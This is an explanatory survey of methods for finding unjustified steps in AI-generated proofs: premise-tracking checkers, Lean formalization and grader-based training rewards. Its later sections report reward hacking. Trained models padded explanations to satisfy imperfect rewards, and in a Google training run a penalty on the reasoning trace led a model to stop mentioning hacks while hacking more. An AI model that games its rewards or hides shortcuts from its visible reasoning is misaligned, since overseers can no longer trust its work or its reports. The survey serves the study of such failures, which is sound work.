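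A grader can reliably reject a proof without checking the argument if the statement is known to be false. In MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark, models are asked to prove false statements made by altering results from recent papers. Any claimed proof must contain an error, so the judge only has to recognise whether the model claims to have one. Of the models available in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 72%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%, where a high score means that the model rarely claimed to prove a false statement. The benchmark tests how far a model's confidence can be trusted, and experts don't need to check the proofs. However, it can't show whether a proof of a true statement is complete.

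## Checking each step against its premises, and formal proof

A grader that reads a whole proof can accept a step because it follows from an earlier claim, even if nobody proved the earlier claim. Several methods try to prevent this by testing each step only against claims that have already passed. They share a procedure:

1. Split the text into separate claims.
2. Record which earlier claims each one uses.
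3. Test whether the claim follows from those claims alone.
4. Let later steps use the claim only if it passes.

Suppose that a trace about the domino board with four squares missing makes three claims:

- Claim 1: six white squares and six black ones remain.
- Claim 2: a tiling exists, by claim 1.
- Claim 3: the tiling has six dominoes, by claims 1 and 2.

Claim 3 does follow from the other two, since six dominoes cover twelve squares, so a checker that takes earlier claims for granted will accept it. Under the procedure, claim 2 fails and can't serve as a premise, so claim 3 fails too. (Checking a proof in blocks leaves out the last rule, because it assumes that the results each block uses are correct.)

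Methods differ in who records the premises. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), GPT-5 identifies the earlier steps that a step directly relies on, which should be enough to verify it fully. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the reasoning model first thinks freely, then writes a list in which every step names fewer than five premises, one rule of inference and one conclusion in Lean's syntax. In *LogicTrack* (2026), a logic solver checks each step while the model is still reasoning. A new step may use only the problem's premises and previously verified conclusions, and the result of each check helps steer the search for the next step.

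### Soundness as a probability

In ordinary language it is often unclear whether one claim follows from another. Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES), a July 2025 method by You et al., is designed for such cases. It uses a function, E, that estimates the probability that a list of premises entails a claim. To compute E, a language model picks one of seven labels from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a fixed table converts the label into a number from 0 to 1.

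Let α be a list of zeros and ones that records which of the claims before $C_{n+k}$ are available as premises, and let C(α) be the available claims. Each base claim, which the problem supplies, is available with a probability chosen in advance. A derived claim becomes available with the probability that the premises available at that point entail it. The score of the k-th derived claim is its average probability of being entailed, over all possible sets of premises:

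$$\tau_k = \sum_{\alpha} \Pr[\alpha]\; E\big(C(\alpha),\, C_{n+k}\big).$$

For example, suppose that claim A is sound with probability 0.9. If A is available, claim B follows with probability 0.95. If not, the remaining premises support B with probability only 0.2. The score of B is then

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.875.$$

A checker that assumed A was true would give B a score of 0.95 however doubtful A was. If A were a bare assertion with a score of 0.1, ARES would give B a score of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.275. The doubt carries forward in the same way to any claim that uses B.

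The sum has a term for every possible set of premises, and the number of sets doubles with each claim. ARES therefore estimates the scores by random sampling. One run works as follows:

1. Include each base claim with its given probability.
2. Take the first derived claim and compute the probability that the included claims entail it.
3. Include the derived claim with that probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every later claim, in order.

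The estimate for each claim is the average of its entailment probabilities over N runs. If a chain has m derived claims and

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within ε of the true score. To prove this, You and colleagues use a standard inequality, due to Hoeffding, for averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1. It shows that any one estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Adding this up over m claims gives at most δ when N is as large as stated. For ten claims and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula requires 265 runs.

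The guarantee covers only sampling error. If the language model behind E labels every sentence containing "clearly" as very likely, the true score of those sentences is close to 1, and ARES will estimate it accurately. You et al. acknowledge that the scores are only as good as the entailment model.

They compared ARES with two simpler uses of the same model, GPT-4o-mini. One checks each claim against all earlier claims, assuming those are true, and the other judges the whole chain at once. The table gives the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall separately for sound and unsound claims, then averages the two results.

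| Test set | ARES | Earlier claims taken as true | Whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DeltaBench (long traces) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial proofs) | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The large gains come from the last two sets, which You and colleagues built so that one error invalidates the steps after it. In one ClaimTrees example, a chain derives SG from AZ using a rule that does not exist, then derives C6 from SG using an existing rule. ARES gave both steps a score of 0, while the method that takes earlier claims as true gave the second step a score of 1. On artificial chains of up to 50 steps, ARES kept a score of at least 0.89, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

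On the two existing test sets, taking earlier claims as true worked almost as well as premise tracking. According to You et al., this is because errors in those sets spread less and annotators did not always mark the steps an error had spoiled. How much premise tracking helps on real traces therefore remains uncertain. A weak entailment model can also cancel the benefit. With Qwen3-4B, which tended to accept whatever claim came next, ARES scored only 0.50 on DeltaBench.

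### Traces as programs

ARES relies on a language model's judgment at every step. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, hand part of the work to an ordinary program. Their system treats a trace as a series of changes to a table of variables. Every step has one of four types and must name its premises:

- A "compute" step assigns a value to a variable, and the program recalculates it.
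- An "assume" step brings in something from the problem or from background knowledge.
- A "deduce" step draws a conclusion, if possible by a listed rule such as modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and P, infer Q).
- A "conclude" step states the answer.

The program also checks that each premise comes from an earlier step and, where it can, that the variables satisfy the problem's constraints. A language model judges the deductions and assumptions one at a time, along with any constraint that can't be turned into a formula. If a check fails, the reasoning model receives a report that identifies the failed step and tries again, up to five times.

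In the trace about the maths and English books, the multiplication is correct, so the program would accept it. The mistaken claim about six starting positions is a deduction, so only the language model could catch it.

The "assume" steps can let unverified assertions through. One model call lists the problem's facts and assumptions without seeing the trace, so it can't adjust them to fit the trace. But the next call, which translates the trace, is instructed to add any further assumptions that the trace states. The audit then checks whether an assumption is consistent with the problem, not whether the problem supports it. A convenient claim that contradicts nothing could therefore pass, though not under *Theoria*'s stricter rule about given facts.

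Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 30 AIME problems from 2025, on planning a robot's route around obstacles, and on CLUTRR, where a model works out family relationships from a story. The table shows the share of correct final answers when Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking did both the reasoning and the checking. In Chain-of-Verification, the comparison method, a model writes questions to check its own draft.

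| Task | No checks | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Route planning | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| Family relationships | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

The gain on AIME is only two problems, from 25 to 27, but the gain on route planning is large. The program could recalculate 62% to 71% of the computations in the planning traces and 81% in the AIME traces. In the stories about families it could recalculate under 3%, and there VeryTrace did no better than the simpler method. When Zhong and colleagues replaced every mechanical check with a model's judgment, the AIME score fell back to 25 problems (83.3%), and the score on the largest planning maps fell from 82% to 77%.

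A separate small test on school-level word problems measured how well the system detects bad steps, which final answers don't show. The system accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. These error rates are good, but the problems are far easier than the proofs in which experts find gaps.

### When the checker fills the gap

An automated theorem prover goes further than recalculation because it searches for a proof. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MATP, a system that uses a prover called Vampire. GPT-4o first translates the problem's premises, the proposed conclusion and every step of a response into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Vampire then tries to derive each step, and its negation, from the problem's premises. MATP labels a step true if Vampire derives it, false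 if Vampire derives its negation, and unknown if Vampire derives neither. Invented facts are usually labelled unknown.

MATP also looks for a path from the steps to the conclusion. It goes through the true steps in order, skips any that follow from the steps it has already kept, and tests whether the kept steps settle the conclusion. This separates answers that the steps support from answers that are right by luck.

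Ten models each answered 1,083 logic problems, producing 10,830 responses. People labelled every step in a sample of 600 responses. The table compares the macro-F1 of MATP with that of two models asked to label the steps directly.

| Problem set | MATP | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD (artificial) | 94% | 48% | 61% |
| ProofWriter (artificial) | 91% | 49% | 42% |
| FOLIO (written by people) | 84% | 45% | 38% |

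MATP is clearly better at this task, but the task is not to find gaps. Zheng and colleagues report that the two models often rejected correct steps that left several inferences implicit. Under the labels, such a rejection is an error, but a strict referee might make the same objection.

Vampire does not reject a step for missing inferences, because it finds them itself. If a response states the final conclusion as a step without arguing for it, and the premises entail it, MATP labels the step true. The published algorithm then keeps the step and, since the conclusion entails itself, counts the response as having a valid path.

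This problem affects any test of whether a claim follows from its premises. The rules for placing kings on a chessboard entail that at most 16 fit, so a perfect test would accept that claim in one step, even if the text left out the argument about 2 × 2 blocks and gave the reader no way to see why the claim follows. To find such gaps, a method has to limit the size of a step as well as its premises. The required format of one named rule and fewer than five premises does this. VeryTrace has a similar list of rules, but adds a "direct deduction" category for anything that fits none of them.

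### Errors in splitting, recording and translating

Every stage before the test can distort the argument. ARES assumes that the text is already divided into separate claims, and it can't detect an error within a single claim. MATP splits a response into sentences and drops those it identifies as speculative from expressions such as "possible", "not necessarily" and "contradict". The filter might therefore delete the key sentence of a proof by contradiction.

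People make mistakes in recording premises too. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) examined 386 derivations for FOLIO problems, in which human annotators wrote out each step and cited its premises. The language model o3-mini translated the steps into logic, and the solver Z3 tested each step against its cited premises alone. Only 202 derivations (52%) passed at every step and reached the required conclusion.

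Of the 230 steps that did not follow from their cited premises, 191 did follow from the problem's full set of premises, so only their citations were at fault. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 by hand and found 21 reasoning errors, 11 translation errors and 7 errors in the dataset's annotations. A strict test of cited premises therefore flags many steps that a reader could fix by adding a reference, while a test against all the premises, as in MATP, passes them. Ansari and Liza ran the strict test first and the broader one on the steps that failed, which separates steps with incomplete citations from those that do not follow even from the full set of premises.

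Translation errors can make the solver accept a faulty step or reject a sound one. Of 50 steps that passed, four had been translated into formulas that did not match the original sentences. In MATP's test, Vampire's verdict on the conclusion matched the known answer more than 99% of the time for artificial problems, but only 71% of the time for FOLIO. About 88% of the FOLIO premises were translated correctly, but one wrong premise can change the verdict on a whole problem.

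When MATP's verdict on the conclusion disagreed with the known answer, the system translated everything again, up to three attempts in all. On a new problem, it would have no known answer to check against, so it couldn't distinguish a bad translation from a bad argument.

A mistranslation can also make the premises contradict each other. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every claim, so a naive test would then approve any step. Ansari and Liza check for contradictory premises separately, and MATP returns an error if Vampire can prove both a claim and its negation.

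### What a proof assistant guarantees

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the system's axioms and the definitions the statement uses. Jiang and colleagues stress that acceptance establishes only this. People still have to judge whether the statement expresses the intended problem and whether the result is new.

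Lean lets an author postpone a proof by writing "sorry" in its place:

```
theorem always_prime (n : ℕ) : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  sorry
```

The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n is false at n = 40, but Lean accepts it as a theorem, with a warning, if a placeholder stands in for the proof. Later theorems can then use it. An author can also declare the claim as an axiom, which needs no proof and produces no warning. In both cases, a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on will show that the claim was never proved, even if the theorem relies on it only through many intermediate steps. Unverified assertions that a reader might overlook in prose are therefore easy to find in Lean.

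Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, describe an AI agent formalizing a theorem of Grothendieck from a textbook proof. The agent wrote down intermediate claims with "sorry" in place of proofs, proved some, and reorganized the others, so the number of missing proofs rose and fell. At one point it jumped from 3 to 24, after the agent removed settings that had allowed Lean extra time on slow proofs. The agent had a complete proof after nine days of work.

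Ilin and Nugent wrote the statement of the theorem by hand, using only definitions from Lean's standard mathematical library, so the agent could not choose definitions that would make the theorem trivial. The agent introduced 62 definitions of its own for the proof, and the expert review judged only one of them well designed. Most were too narrow for other projects to reuse, but their quality did not affect the theorem because its statement used none of them.

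### Whether the formal statement means the same thing

A formal statement can hide an unverified assertion inside a definition. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in which an author defines $n_e$ as the smallest natural number n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, then sets $r = 1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. The algebra is trivial, but the definition of $n_e$ assumes that such an n exists.

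The equation $x_1 + x_2 - n = 0$ always has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so there is no $n$ for which it has no solution. But the standard Lean function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore sets $n_e = 0$ and $r = 1$ and accepts the identity, with no "sorry" and no extra axiom. A careless translation into Lean hides the false assumption that such an $n$ exists.

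Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every equation in a certain family, whether such a definition refers to anything. This task is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of predicting whether a given program will ever stop. They conclude that no AI system can translate all mathematics faithfully. The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show how often translations fail in practice. A cautious translator could require a proof that the number exists before using the definition, and report a gap if it found no proof.

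In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted. Lean users soon found serious errors. Meta reported in its paper that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy looked through them and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had also checked the meaning of the translations, but mainly with other AI systems.

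Even an exact translation of a problem's official wording into Lean may miss what people wanted to know, and Lean can't settle disputes about whether it does. For example, Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that the Navier–Stokes proof OpenAI announced seemed to qualify for the million-dollar prize, but only through a "controversial loophole".

### Formal proofs that depart from the written argument

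If the formal statement is right and Lean accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true, but the written proof may still be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof based on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted the result, which is a valid proof but not the one the model was asked to formalise.

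The model also replaced a correct argument. The theorem was that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative for a real symmetric matrix A. The written proof first changes to a basis in which A is diagonal. The Lean proof skips this step and uses the fact that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of A's entries.

These substitutions result naturally from how automatic formalization often works. The system drafts a Lean proof, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop compares the draft with the written proof. If the written proof has a gap, the system can succeed only by supplying its own argument there, so the two versions are most likely to differ at the gaps.

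Bastounis and colleagues found such differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, with help from GPT-6 Astra and a lot of manual checking. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of an equation's solution by the first m + 4 derivatives of F, the given function on the equation's right-hand side. The closest theorem in the Lean files is weaker because it needs m + 5 derivatives of F.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k on a two-dimensional grid. Solving the equation slows the decay of the terms by one power of |k|, and taking m derivatives slows it by m more. So if F has m + 4 derivatives, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for the sum over the grid to converge. The Lean proof uses a more general lemma that requires the terms to shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so F needs one more derivative. This short calculation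 shows that the paper's estimate is correct, but the theorem proved in Lean is weaker and doesn't establish it.

A second, larger difference is in the bound on a term involving pressure. The paper bounds this term by one measure of the fluid's velocity. The Lean version's bound also depends on a measure of how quickly the velocity changes from place to place, and is proved by a different argument. The Lean bound doesn't by itself imply the paper's.

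Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and two mismatched estimates are not evidence that it is. They conclude that the paper needs the same refereeing as any other. Refereeing matters most to readers who want to reuse a lemma or understand the method. A formal proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided that the formal statement matches the theorem.

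To verify the written argument as well, someone would have to formalize each lemma as the paper states it and compare each proof with its Lean counterpart. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid this work, because someone still has to check the translation and compare it with the paper's original argument.

### Automatic formalization in late 2026

According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, automatic formalization improved sharply over the summer of 2026. In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. Experts concluded that the formalization was correct, unlike Meta's textbooks. By 9 November, Anthropic could do the same work in 30 hours.

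The startup Axiom Math then announced four formalizations in quick succession, including the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are satisfied with the results. By 10 November there was also a formal version of Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott first announced the proof, which is more than 500 pages long, in 2013.

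A formal proof of a single famous theorem is the easiest kind to trust. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses only basic arithmetic, so many people can confirm that the formal version is right, and the kernel checks the 13 million lines of proof. A textbook contains thousands of statements and definitions, and someone has to compare the formal version of each with the original. This may be part of why Meta's project failed, although Axiom's success with the Stacks Project shows that the problem is manageable.

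While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Formalization can therefore expose errors that referees missed, but only if the system or the people running it record each place where the formal proof had to depart from the text. A system that stops as soon as Lean accepts a proof fixes the same errors without reporting them.

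## Penalising unjustified steps in training and prompts

Developers can also use a check that finds gaps in finished proofs to change how a model writes them, by giving a correct answer a smaller reward in training when its proof has a gap. People who set problems can discourage gaps without any training, through the way they score wrong proofs or through instructions in the prompt.

### One score for the whole solution

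Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score from a small grader model. Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote a rubric for each problem, aimed at the types of false positive that the researchers had found earlier. A rubric might require a solution to check the conditions for an algebraic step or to show how each step leads to the next. The grader reads the problem, the rubric and the solution, writes an analysis, and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10. The reward is this score divided by 10.

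The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems, one with the outcome reward and one with the rubric reward. On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% for the outcome-reward copy and 62.6% for the rubric-reward copy. Standard Pass@1024, which ignores the reasoning, was about 58% and 84% respectively. Much of the gain in Verified Pass@1024 therefore came from reaching right answers on more problems. The gap between the two metrics was 31.2 percentage points for the outcome-reward copy and still 21.3 for the rubric-reward copy.

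The reward had very different effects on different types of false positive:

| Type | Outcome reward | Rubric reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Neglected operational preconditions | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 | −22% |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 | +76% |

The reward may have removed fewer unjustified assumptions than sudden jumps to the answer because assumptions can be harder to see in the text. For example, the assumption that a triangle is equilateral can look like part of the problem. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise in outcome irrelevance to longer derivations, which have more room for small slips that don't affect the answer.

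Of the solutions the grader scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% were false positives, so training still gave full reward to some solutions with gaps. Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples used to train the grader, and judged the final results. A comparison with human graders found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of having a rubric from the benefit of learning from a stronger model.

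### Credit for each step

A rubric score for the whole solution still gives every token the same advantage. Xie and colleagues instead attach each rubric item to a step. GPT-5 wrote their rubrics by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Each item describes a good step, a common error such as a logical leap, or a valuable extra such as a second method. A judge model decides which items a response meets and in which step.

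Let $d_{k,i}$ be the sum of the credits and penalties for step k of response i, and let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of these sums over the responses to the same problem. Every token in step k then has the advantage

$$\hat{A}_{k,i} = A_i + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage, based mainly on the final answer.

The problem about kings on a chessboard shows what this changes. Suppose step 2 of each response is meant to show that at most 16 kings fit, and the rubric gives 0.8 for a valid argument and −1 for a bare claim. Suppose also that the judge treats the miscounted blocks as an error in a later step.

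| Step 2 of the response | Final answer | Outcome advantage | Step term | Total for step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block argument | Right | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| "Clearly no arrangement does better" | Right | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Block argument, miscounted later | Wrong | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| "Clearly no arrangement does better" | Wrong | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The outcome reward gave both right answers the same advantage. Training now reinforces only the block argument, not the bare claim.

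This works only if the responses differ. If all four contained the bare claim, the step term would be zero for each, and training would again reinforce the claim wherever the answer was right. The method therefore can't teach a model to supply an argument it never finds. It also compares steps by position, although step 2 of one response may serve a different purpose from step 2 of another.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their non-thinking modes. It raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.57 points for the smaller model and 2.75 for the larger, compared with giving each response a single rubric score. On AIME 2025, the share of responses with a right answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. According to the study, every response with a right answer after this training had only correct steps, though this may be partly because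 the judge overlooked gaps in the reasoning.

### Rewards for single sentences

Judging a sentence doesn't require a rubric if the prompt contains all the evidence. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a given text. They call a sentence faithful if the text supports it. Faithfulness in this sense is a kind of justification, and does not measure whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

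A small checking model compares each sentence in the trace with the text. If the final answer is wrong, every token in the trace gets a reward of −1. If it is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported sentence gets −1.

This reward had a loophole. The models learned to write sentences that were correct but added nothing, since each one earned +1. To close it, the researchers count how often the trace has returned to the same earlier sentence. If a supported sentence closely resembles an earlier one, and this is the L-th such return, its reward is

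$$\max(0,\; 1 - 0.2L).$$

The first repetition earns 0.8 and the fifth earns nothing. A separate penalty applies to repeated phrases.

When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the method also has the model keep everything before it and write a new continuation. Training then compares the two versions, which are identical up to that sentence. The table shows the results of removing one component of the method at a time, using a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy is an F1 score for the overlap with the reference answer.

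| Training | Answers supported by the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Outcome reward only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Without the penalty for uninformative sentences | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| Without the penalty for repeated phrases | 74.1% | 54.7 |
| Without second continuations | 67.2% | 54.3 |

With sentence rewards but no second continuations, the model's answers were hardly better supported than the untrained model's. Marking a sentence as bad evidently helped much less than also giving the model a better one. The penalty for uninformative sentences made the smallest difference, even though it addresses a real loophole.

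The full method reduced the share of unsupported sentences in traces with right answers from 21.0% to 7.5% on questions about news articles. Training with the outcome reward alone made the answers better supported but the traces less well supported.

### Graders as rewards for proofs

A proof has no final number to compare with a known answer, so a model that learns to write proofs needs a grader from the start. Shao and colleagues trained one for DeepSeekMath-V2. Experts scored model-written proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader's reward for predicting a score s′ when the experts gave s was

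$$1 - |s' - s|.$$

Under this formula, the grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct score of 0 while citing a flaw that didn't exist. The researchers trained a second model to check whether each reported flaw exists and justifies the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by that model's rating. The average quality of the grader's reports, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Better reports matter because a model that revises its proof to fix an invented flaw may break a correct step.

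The grader's score determines 76% of the proof-writing model's reward, and accurate self-assessment determines the other 24%. The model therefore loses 38% of the total reward for omitting details and 76% for a critical gap.

A fixed grader would miss more gaps as the proofs improved and their gaps became harder to find. Shao and colleagues retrained theirs on new proofs, which they labelled by running the grader many times and having the second model confirm the reported flaws. In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. The finished system scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. That result reflects both the training and a large search with up to 64 checks of every proof.

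Later projects simplified the method. For *QED-Nano* (2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues trained a model with only four billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each problem, listing intermediate results that earn points and claims that earn none. One scheme gives no credit for asserting an inequality without the required justification. During training, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, used the schemes to grade 16 responses per problem, and GRPO turned the scores into advantages.

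Before this reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned their model on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. Separate scores show how much each stage contributed:

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After imitating proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 40.0% | 44.9% |

Rewards from the grader added almost 12 points on ProofBench, which shows that such rewards can improve proofs. But nearly the whole gain on IMO-ProofBench came from imitation, so these rewards can't be assumed to account for all of a proof model's progress.

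Moshkov and colleagues trained the reinforcement-learning version of Nemotron with the reward from DeepSeekMath-V2, leaving out the self-assessment part. They kept only the 9,597 problems that the original model solved in one, two or three of four attempts, so that scores would usually differ among attempts at the same problem. The average score GPT-5.5 gave to new proofs rose quickly during training.

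Lean can supply a reward for individual steps that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument, so confident phrasing can't influence it. However, the model has to write its proof in Lean. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the complete proof with rewards for single tactics, the commands that make up a Lean proof. Once one tactic fails, the error carries over to the tactics after it.

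### Pleasing the grader without a better argument

Training repeatedly rewards whatever the grader accepts, so a model can make a habit of exploiting a weakness in the grader that rarely matters in a single evaluation. Measuring the damage requires knowing the true quality of every response, so *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate it. A model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, citing some of the request's ten features. The program identifies exactly which features were responsible, and the true score is high if the explanation cites those features and no others.

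One imperfect reward asked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes a sufficient list insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one, it cited eight features where three would have done. The researchers trained a model with four billion parameters for 150 steps under each of several rewards, starting from a true score of 0.731:

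| Reward in training | Final score under that reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Features are sufficient | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Responsible features are included | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

A model's developers normally see only the middle column. In that column, the three imperfect rewards did better than the true one, although the explanations had become slightly worse. In repeat runs, training for sufficiency always did worse than training on the true score, by varying amounts.

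Rewarding only the decision failed in a different way. Nearly every response soon had the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps the rewards were all equal and the model learned nothing. An imperfect reward isn't always harmful, though. The results were about as good when a language model extracted the cited features as when a fixed program did so exactly. The task is much simpler than grading a proof, but the padding resembles a proof that mentions every item in a rubric without establishing any of them.

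*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses an even simpler test. A model has to replace six digits according to a table, and the reward depends only on the last replacement. An answer with five wrong replacements can therefore receive the same reward as a perfect one. Similarly, a grader that checks whether a conclusion follows from a lemma, but doesn't require a proof of the lemma, can reward an argument whose lemma is false.

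There is less evidence that models learn to persuade graders of bad proofs. Qu and colleagues had an experienced evaluator compare a sample of their model's proofs with the scores from Gemini 3 Pro, and found no clear case of this. Gemini's scores were sometimes slightly too high, and in one extreme, geometry-like case it gave far too much credit to a long calculation with an algebraic error and many gaps. Other models often tried the same approach, so the researchers don't think their model had learned it as a trick. Model graders also overrated two Nemotron proofs at the 2026 olympiad. If graders miss the same kinds of errors, training on their scores will reward proofs with those errors, whether or not a model is exploiting this on purpose.

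Excessive length is a more common problem. The rubric in Xie and colleagues' comparison method gave credit for visible effort, such as checking and correcting a step. On AIME 2025, 48.1% of the resulting model's responses repeatedly rewrote and rechecked steps, often without finishing. Xie and colleagues argue that their own method removes the incentive for this, but it only reduced the share to 26.5%, and a model can still raise the step term by writing steps that the judge scores highly.

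Mang and colleagues' rubric reward also made solutions longer. They deny that the model was gaining reward just by being verbose, because longer responses were slightly less likely to be correct and sound (a correlation of −0.24). That correlation doesn't rule out a reward for verbosity, which would appear as a link between length and the grader's score, not between length and soundness. The correlation could also reflect difficulty, since harder problems tend to produce both longer responses and more failures.

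Long responses can come from fine-tuning as well as from the reward. After Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on long proofs, it sometimes rambled for hundreds of thousands of tokens, although none of the training examples exceeded 45,000. Reinforcement learning then made its responses shorter.

### Penalties on the trace

The grader in DeepSeekMath-V2 scores a finished proof, while the rewards from Nie and colleagues apply to sentences in the trace. The difference matters because a model penalised for what appears in its trace can leave the penalised behaviour out of the trace and still do it.

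Google saw this by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

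If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number of silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty on the trace caused the silence. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

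The experiment was about shortcuts rather than gaps in proofs, but the same thing could plausibly happen with gaps. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "I can't prove this lemma, so I'll assume it for now." Penalising that sentence encourages the model to prove the lemma, but also to leave out the admission, which is much easier. The trace would then present the lemma as an established fact, turning an acknowledged assumption into an unverified assertion.

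Penalising gaps in the write-up carries less of this risk, because the model can still guess, doubt and abandon ideas in its trace. A proof that openly leaves a lemma unproved gets a low score, as does one that hides the gap, if the grader notices. The reward still affects the trace indirectly, since GRPO usually reinforces a trace along with the well-rated proof it leads to, but it doesn't depend on whether the trace itself looks rigorous.

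A penalty on the trace may still be worthwhile where it visibly improves the reasoning. In Nie and colleagues' study, a checker model that was not used in training also found fewer unsupported sentences in the traces, so the gain wasn't specific to one checker. Neither checker could detect whether the reasoning model still relied on claims it no longer wrote down.

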